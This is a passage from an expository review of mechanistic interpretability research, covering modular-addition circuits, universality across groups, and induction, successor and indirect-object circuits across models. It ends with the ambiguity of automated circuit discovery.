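All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The angle of that line is half the angle the network needs, so it still has to double it. One way is to use |cos t| − |sin t| as an approximation to cos 2t, since two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation is exact at 0° and 45° but gives 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5°, and the trained networks used more complicated combinations. The resulting score is approximately

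|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When p = 5, the sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2. The points for 3 and 4 are neighbours on the circle, so their midpoint is 0.809 from the centre. The points for 0 and 2 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.309 away.

| Candidate | Clock, either pair | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
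|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |
| Margin | 0.691 | 0.559 | 0.214 |

Both methods get both sums right. But suppose someone compresses the network to save memory, and the rounding errors raise a wrong answer's score by 0.4 relative to the right one's. The Clock would still get both sums right, whereas the Pizza could get 0 + 2 wrong. A specification containing only "adds modulo 5" would omit this difference.

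Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in a trained Pizza network when they removed all but one of its circles. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles, the Pizza network scored 91.4 percent, while a network with ordinary attention scored 100 percent.

The Pizza formula gives the differences between a and b at which each circle contributes least. The network's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Their multiplying factors fall to 0.027 when a and b differ by 26, 10 and 2 respectively (or by 59 minus those numbers). Because these differences are not the same for each circle, the others can still contribute when one is weak. In a Pizza network with different frequencies, the circles would be weakest at different values.

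The team also varied the strength of attention continuously between fixed and ordinary, and varied the width of the network. The method switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and the switch required stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others.

These comparisons cover only networks that place numbers on circles. Among runs that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34 percent of one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers passed the team's test for circles. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have had slightly imperfect circles. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left those methods for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across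 modular-addition studies, citing seven of them. This is a fair summary of the solutions researchers have analysed, but it may not cover all the solutions networks learn.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two in which every combination can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality across a family of tasks based on such groups.

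They proposed that networks solve all of them with a generalized Clock. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by 2πka/p. To score a candidate c, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b by the inverse of the matrix for c and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. For rotations, this gives 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the Clock's score. Each group has a limited number of basic representations, which for modular addition correspond to the frequencies k.

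The team trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and also trained an MLP on S₅ with 50 seeds. They found signs of the proposed algorithm in every network they analysed, but the networks did not all learn the same representations. On S₅, networks most often learned two representations, one that records only whether a permutation is odd or even and the four-dimensional standard representation. Some networks learned other representations, or more than two. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs.

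Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models, from weak universality, in which models follow common principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They concluded that their results supported the weak version and contradicted the strong one. Under weak universality, researchers could list the parts a new network might contain but would have to examine it to learn which ones it has.

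#### A rival explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) soon disputed even the common principle in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the setup with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the odd-or-even representation. They proposed that the networks instead test simple facts about the result.

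Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when j = m. A neuron can detect this if one input contributes a number that depends on j and the other contributes the negative of the corresponding number for m, so that the two cancel when j = m. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and final position, are enough to identify the result. The rearrangements that pass a given test form a coset of a subgroup.

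Such a test depends only on whether the neuron's input is zero. A ReLU is poorly suited to this because it also outputs zero for negative inputs. The team replaced it with an absolute value, which is zero only at zero. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the average loss, the measure of error used in training, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix explanation does not predict.

#### A test of both explanations

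Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined 100 networks trained on S₅ and found in every one the properties that each earlier team had reported. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. The matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, so a circuit needs 25 neurons. For another four-dimensional representation, it has ten, so a circuit needs 100. This difference probably explains why networks learn the standard representation more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

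Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to use them to guarantee the network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates its margin, and works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Where the margin exceeds that difference, the real network must be right. If an explanation describes the network well, the program can guarantee high accuracy without trying every input.

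The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time exhaustive testing took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. The team inspected the failures and found that many of the networks lacked some of the expected neuron pairs or combined them inconsistently.

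The networks without guarantees still answered essentially every question correctly, so a failed proof doesn't mean the network is faulty. The team also acknowledged that their proof for the coset explanation might have been too pessimistic. But all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, and those descriptions weren't enough to establish how well any of them worked, whereas an engineer should be able to establish that from a component's specification.

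### One algorithm for all the circuits

Two networks can look different because researchers describe them in unsuitable terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication, for example, found that networks used every frequency, which suggested a method unlike the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, a network can add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

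*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* makes a similar but more abstract argument about the Clock and the Pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the number that fits both results.

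A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same algorithm in different ways, and the coset circuits for rearrangements are closely related to it.

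The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, fixed and ordinary attention, a range of training settings, and prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, nearly all neurons closely fit the sum of a wave in input a and a wave in input b with the same frequency. In most settings, the team could replace the neurons with these idealized waves without reducing accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The team tested only modular addition and conjectured that the findings extend to all groups.

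#### Predicting the number of frequencies

The abstract algorithm makes a quantitative prediction. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. According to the paper's theorem, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and a probability of 95 percent, p = 59 requires six frequencies and p = 10,000 requires ten. The number of frequencies should therefore grow only logarithmically with p, and it did in the trained networks, across moduli of very different sizes. One exception was a one-layer MLP without a trainable embedding, which learned a neuron type for every available frequency. The team doesn't know why.

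With this theorem, someone planning to train a network on a larger modulus could estimate how many frequencies it will use, although not which ones. But the theorem assumes the Clock's scores, which lack the factor in the Pizza's scores that depends on a − b. It would therefore overestimate a Pizza network's margin on the pairs where the network is weakest.

#### A shared geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. They trained 703 networks of each of four types with p = 59: transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs of numbers.

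Three of the types formed a disc, the shape the midpoints make in the Pizza. These included the transformers with ordinary attention, one of which was a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. That network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

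The MLPs with side-by-side inputs instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles for a and b separate. Flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc, so the team argues that all four types factor the same overall map in different ways.

How similar the two kinds of transformer are depends on the measurement. One measure compared where neurons respond most strongly, with 0 meaning identical distributions. The two kinds differed by 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side MLPs by 0.17 or more. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured whether a network's scores react in the same way to small changes in a and in b. On that property, the two kinds differed by 0.78, listed as very strong in the paper's table.

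The new results also don't account for Zhong and colleagues' experiment, in which removing circles impaired a transformer with fixed attention, while one with ordinary attention kept working. The disc appears in the first layer, and how the rest of the network uses it may still affect which sums come out wrong.

### What the shared description leaves out

At the most abstract level, both kinds of network map two numbers to their sum, but they have different weaknesses. The neurons that form a disc respond less as a and b move apart, while those that form a torus respond almost equally to all pairs. If researchers treated the networks as one component because they compute the same sum, they would lose the information they need to predict which inputs are at risk of error.

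A less abstract description could keep that information. It could give the circuit's frequencies, the strength of each circle and the way the scores depend on a − b, just as a resistor's specification gives its resistance. Researchers would have to measure these in each trained network, because they vary with the seed and the architecture. But they wouldn't have to rediscover the algorithm each time, and they could calculate from the measurements which input pairs the network would handle worse if it lost a circle. Weak universality is enough for this, though it doesn't let researchers predict the values before training.

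For some tasks, researchers can calculate from the task alone which part of the input space a network will come to use. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) did this for S₅ and found two candidates, each occupying 16 of the 120 dimensions. All 20 ordinary training runs favoured the same candidate, and by the end a median of 90.5 percent of the embedding, measured by its squared size, was in it. In eight of the runs the share was only between 33 and 57 percent, yet those networks also solved the task.

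Jeong and colleagues also predicted failures. A network that receives only whether each rearrangement is odd or even can narrow the result to 60 possibilities, so it can be right at most one time in 60. The team calculated such ceilings for 157 restricted setups, and the trained networks' accuracies were on average within 3 percent of the calculated values. On S₅, one restriction left every network with exactly 149 correct answers out of 8,640, as predicted.

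These predictions are impressive, but they work because the restriction removes information that any network would need. They don't show how a particular circuit will behave when it has all the information but some of its parts are noisy. The method also works only if the group's structure is visible in the inputs, and it can't explain why one of the two candidates always won.

Language models receive text, in which that structure is much less explicit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses one mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This mechanism consists of several circles, like those in the small networks, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Someone who knew only the small networks would probably have looked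 for circles with a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays.

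## Whether language-model circuits recur across seeds, sizes and architectures

Researchers have repeatedly found some of the same circuits in different language models, even though many mechanisms could help a model predict the next token in all kinds of text. The networks trained on modular addition had only that task to learn.

### Induction heads

The best evidence of recurrence is for induction heads, which continue repeated text with the help of a previous-token head. In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled at Mrs", with each word as one token, the previous-token head adds information about the first "Mrs" to the residual stream at "Dursley". This leads the induction head to attend from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley", which makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

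The circuit works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training. It also has a predictable weakness: when a repeated word is followed by a new one, the circuit still makes the earlier continuation more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports both effects in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. Once the models had formed induction heads, they predicted the last part of "Dursleys" better than before. But they did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

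The team, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. The weights of the larger ones were too complicated to read, so the team defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability. The study therefore shows that heads with this function recur, but it does not show directly that those in large models use the same two-head circuit.

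Models with more than one layer formed induction heads at every size. The heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. One-layer models never formed them, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head, which must be in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues used this explanation to predict the effect of a change to the architecture. They let each head match against a mixture of a token and the one before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. If the explanation was right, one-layer models should now be able to use earlier text in the way that only deeper models could before. One-layer models did gain this ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than usual. The team used knowledge of how a circuit works to predict the behaviour of an architecture they had not yet trained, which is close to what engineers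 do with components.

The induction circuit also seems to recur across seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with two layers of eight heads, from four seeds. For each head, they estimated how changes in its weights would affect the prediction of different kinds of token. Plots of these estimates had a very similar overall structure in all four networks, with some differences in detail. Repeated text separated from other text in the plots as the induction circuit formed. This adds to Trott's finding that previous-token heads develop on almost the same schedule across seeds of Pythia.

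#### Their share of in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they can use what came before, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 while the induction heads were forming, then stayed there in models of very different sizes. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

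"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The evidence was strong for small models without MLP blocks, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the paper had no ablations and only 15 training checkpoints each. It also acknowledged that some other change, such as learning to combine heads from different layers, could have enabled both induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

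Later ablations support the proposal for one narrow task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that had to learn the pattern in artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

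Attention heads other than induction heads may contribute more to performance when a prompt contains worked examples of a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates induction heads from function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. In Pythia and GPT-2 models, the two types were distinct but correlated. This weakens the evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning because the two arise at the same time. Researchers can expect a new transformer to have induction heads, but they would have to measure how much of its performance depends on them.

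### Successor heads

Successor heads turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, tested for them with eight lists, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each item through a model's first MLP block and then directly through one attention head, and checked which tokens became more likely. The head passed on "Monday" if it made "Tuesday" more likely than any other day. A head that passed on more than half the items across the lists counted as a successor head.

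Such heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. These families differ in architecture and training data, so the evidence covers more than differences in random seed.

Gould and colleagues also studied the input to the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that correspond to the last digit of an item's position in its series. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals correctly predicted the last digit for 94 of 102 items from the other lists. They saw similar number representations in other models. These results fit the finding that Llama-3.1-8B handles months with periods such as 10 rather than 12, and they suggest that the heads' inputs recur along with their function.

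The test assumes that a head already attends to the right token, so it doesn't show when the head increments anything in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues checked this separately and found that successor heads matter for predicting, for example, the next number in a numbered list. The heads also do other things, so the name "successor head" specifies only part of what they do.

### The indirect-object circuit

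Induction and successor heads have simple functions. Researchers have also compared a circuit in which several types of head work together. It completes sentences like the one that Sun and Toneva used, in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should predict the indirect object, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small in 2023. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found much the same steps in Pythia:

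1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it.

Copy-suppression heads also affect the result, because they lower the probability of names that have already appeared. This hurts performance in GPT-2 small, where they suppress the right answer, "Mary", but helps in Pythia, where they mainly suppress "John", which appears more often. Someone who assumed that these heads had the same effect in Pythia as in GPT-2 small would therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

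#### Stable steps, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each point, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over that function. The model's main successor head also lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer became better at it. A monitoring tool attached to one of these heads would have stopped working even though the model's performance had hardly changed.

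To find out whether the steps had changed too, the team measured how much each one contributed. For S-inhibition heads, for instance, they calculated

share = effect of removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name-movers / effect of removing all earlier heads' and blocks' input to the name-movers

where the effect is the change in the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". The shares were mostly above 50 percent, and the name-movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 percent of the final step. None of the shares changed dramatically when heads swapped roles.

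The same steps appeared in larger Pythia models, with small differences. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. Name-movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Across four tasks, the correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP blocks in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

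Someone who has studied a small Pythia model could therefore predict which types of head a larger one will use for this task and roughly when they will form. But all these models share an architecture and a training set, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. Sun and Toneva also report a low similarity score between the GPT-2 and Pythia families on this task, which is another reason for caution.

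### A task that only a large model can do

None of these circuits comes from a model with more than 12 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied the usual methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It studied how Chinchilla gives the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions.

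The methods located the circuit well. Its 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effects on the answer. When the team inserted these parts' activations from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Some of the heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it.

The team found it harder to describe precisely how these heads choose a letter. They reduced the information the heads use to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that those dimensions represented "the nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of the information the heads use is specific to the usual letters.

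*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) cites this study as evidence that models use different heads for the same task. But Lieberum and colleagues analysed the circuit in only one model. They could not have compared it with circuits in smaller Chinchilla models, because the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about 25 percent of the time, which is chance. The study shows that researchers can find circuits in a large model, but it does not show that those circuits are already known from other models. It also illustrates a limit of catalogues drawn from small models, which cannot include circuits for tasks that those models fail.

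### From transformers to Mamba

Recurrence across transformers might reflect their common design. Mamba, another type of language model, has no attention heads. Each of its layers keeps a running state that it updates at every token, and a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model to Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data.

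They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most with its own over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a second seed of Pythia, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

| Compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
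| SAEs on another seed of Pythia | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |

Random features would average below about 0.2. Changing the seed lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.044. For more than 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the Pythia model trained with the other seed. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths.

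The best matches were mostly features for single tokens, while more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A lower correlation doesn't always mean that a feature is missing, because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, matched less well. The average correlation was 0.61 when the team looked for Pythia's features in RWKV and 0.49 when they looked for RWKV's features in Pythia.

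Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B X, and later A again. In a transformer, the previous-token head adds information about A at the position of B, and the induction head later retrieves B from there. In Mamba, the convolution combines A and B one position later, at X. Layer 17 of 24 then writes the combination into its running state, which the model uses to predict B when A appears again.

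Both models therefore store B together with the token before it and retrieve B when that earlier token returns. The team considers this the same algorithm. But when they replaced the inputs to Mamba's state one position at a time, only the replacement at X substantially reduced the score for B. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would have correctly expected stored pairs in Mamba but looked for them one token too early. The team doesn't know why Mamba has this delay, which they also saw in an early look at the indirect-object task. They compared the circuits only qualitatively, so their comparison doesn't establish how similar the two are in strength or accuracy.

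### Four tasks in three models

Xu compared circuits for the same tasks in models from separate training projects. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B has much the same design and training data as OLMo, but each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 "experts", only eight of which process any given token. The model therefore uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

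For each task, Xu chose several types of attention head in advance, each defined by where the head attends. Name-movers, for instance, were the heads that attended most selectively from the end of the sentence to the indirect object. Xu then ablated all the selected heads of one type together by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, using ten random draws for most comparisons.

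The table gives the results for the indirect-object task, as changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia, which almost destroyed the ability, but improved accuracy in the other two models. The random controls lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points for the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and by less than 1 point for the name-movers in OLMoE. Xu's table of ten-draw controls leaves out previous-token heads, so the 82-point drop has less support than its size suggests.

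Comparing only the most important type of head in each model misses some agreement between them. S-inhibition heads had almost the same effect in Pythia as in OLMo, and ranked second in Pythia only because previous-token heads had a larger effect. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads contributed to the task in all three models.

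#### Heads that compensate for each other

Xu's result for name-movers in Pythia seems to contradict that of Tigges and colleagues, who found these heads in the indirect-object circuit of every Pythia model they tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Tigges and colleagues traced effects along particular connections, whereas Xu removed whole groups of heads and counted correct answers, so the remaining heads could make up for the loss.

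Xu's results suggest that the name-mover and S-inhibition heads interact. Removing the name-movers alone raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Adding those effects would predict a drop of 26 points, but removing both lowered accuracy by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name. An engineer would need a rule for predicting such combined effects, and researchers don't have one yet.

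#### The other tasks

Xu's other tasks were:

- **Greater-than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- **Successor:** continuing a series of days, months or numbers.
- **Variable binding:** reading where two people live, then giving the right city for one of them.

The table gives the most important type of head for each task and the change in accuracy after its removal.

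| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Attending to the first year, −69 | Attending to the first year, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Attending to the current item, −38 | Attending to the current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Mixed group, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu overstates the differences in concluding that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a main type of head with a similar effect. On variable binding, removing previous-token heads reduced the accuracy of both OLMo and OLMoE by about 41 percent of its original value. These two models have the most in common, so the match fits the general pattern that closely related models have more similar circuits.

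The greater-than results support Xu better. Pythia and OLMo both had heads that attend to the first year. Removing these heads severely reduced Pythia's performance but barely changed OLMo's accuracy, although it weakened OLMo's preference for valid years. Before the removal, both models were 99.6 percent accurate, so this difference did not show in their behaviour.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The most important successor heads in OLMo are all in its first layer, where removing random heads also lowered performance by 58 points on average. Xu also identified successor heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues identified them by what they output. Pythia's top candidate put 91 percent of its attention on the previous item. Xu's results therefore don't show that successor heads, as Gould and colleagues define them, fail to recur.

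Pythia barely managed variable binding, scoring 49 percent with two cities to choose from. When Xu removed the heads that seemed best suited to the task, the model's accuracy rose to 86 percent. Most of those heads attended mainly to the first token of the text and were apparently interfering with the answer.

#### How much weight the comparison can bear

This single-author study covers three models with one seed each, so Xu can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the architecture, the training data or chance. The method also can't find circuits that use head types other than the ones Xu chose. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally build on previous-token heads, since these came first in three of OLMoE's four tasks. In the greater-than task, however, they led only narrowly, with a drop of 6.0 points against 4.6 for the next type.

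Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is another reason for caution. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 57 percent of indirect-object sentences, little better than guessing. But Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped the circuit in this same model, which they could hardly have done if it couldn't perform the task. The prompts or the scoring may explain the discrepancy. The three larger models ranked the right name higher almost every time, so the problem doesn't obviously affect them.

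Xu advises researchers to work out the circuit again for every new model, testing a full list of candidate types each time. The list comes from earlier models, so researchers can still use what they learned from those models to decide where to look, but they can't use it to predict the effects they will find.

### Simplicity and usefulness

Induction heads and successor heads recur across models, each with a function that researchers can test. The indirect-object circuit recurs more loosely, with the same types of head appearing but differing in importance between model families. One possible reason for the difference is that there are fewer ways to implement a simple mechanism.

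Theory offers some support for this in the case of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training can change the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and found that three of those dimensions account for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length.

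But the simplest circuit for a task isn't always the one that forms. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on nothing but a symbolic version of the indirect-object task, with six names and two sentence patterns. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head roughly adds the two names, and the other adds their difference:

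(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

GPT-2 small instead uses a chain of heads across several layers. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because they have to learn many tasks at once. A circuit in a language model can also build on heads that already serve other purposes, such as induction heads. Someone who assumed that training finds the simplest solution would have predicted the wrong circuit for GPT-2 small.

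How often a mechanism helps with next-token prediction may be a better guide to whether it recurs. Induction heads help wherever text repeats, and their formation causes a visible bump in the overall training loss. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks roughly in order of how often they come up in the training data, which would explain why Pythia models of different sizes acquire the same abilities at similar times. Chinchilla's performance on multiple-choice questions also fits this explanation. Copying the letter of a known answer is simple, but the 7-billion-parameter version can't do it, and Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because such questions are rare in training data.

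Induction heads are both simple and useful, so the evidence doesn't fully settle which property explains why they recur. Researchers are also more likely to notice a simple mechanism when it turns up in a second model. More complicated circuits may recur too, but researchers would have to agree on which parts belong to such a circuit before they could recognize it in another model.

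## Whether a discovered circuit has definite boundaries and a specific function

Kevin Wang and colleagues determined the boundary of the indirect-object circuit by hand, testing one component after another. Many researchers now use an algorithm instead. If a circuit's boundary depended only on the network, different algorithms would produce the same boundary, and so would one algorithm run on slightly different examples.

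### How an algorithm finds a circuit

Discovery algorithms treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes if the later one can read what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Pythia-410M has 80,581 such edges. The researcher supplies pairs of prompts, each with a clean prompt that triggers the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. If the behaviour is copying repeated text, the clean prompt could be A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, after which the model should predict D. The corrupted prompt replaces the second A B C with random tokens.

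ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests edges one at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the one from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less accurately. Because testing every edge is slow, other methods, such as EAP-IG, use gradients to estimate all the effects together and keep the highest-scoring edges.

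Deleting edges one at a time can give an arbitrary result. Suppose two routes carry the same information to the output, and either is enough by itself. Removing route 1 changes almost nothing, so the algorithm deletes it. Route 2 is now essential and stays. If the algorithm had started with route 2, it would have kept route 1. Both circuits work, although they have no edges in common, and neither shows that the network has a spare route.

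### How many explanations pass the same test

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team tried every subgraph and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

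Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. A network could compute XOR as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps. The team searched for neurons that responded to interventions just as the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms would. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

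When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits that could explain a network's behavior rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each than their size suggests, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

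These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both perform the indirect-object task perfectly and overlap by only 4.1 percent.

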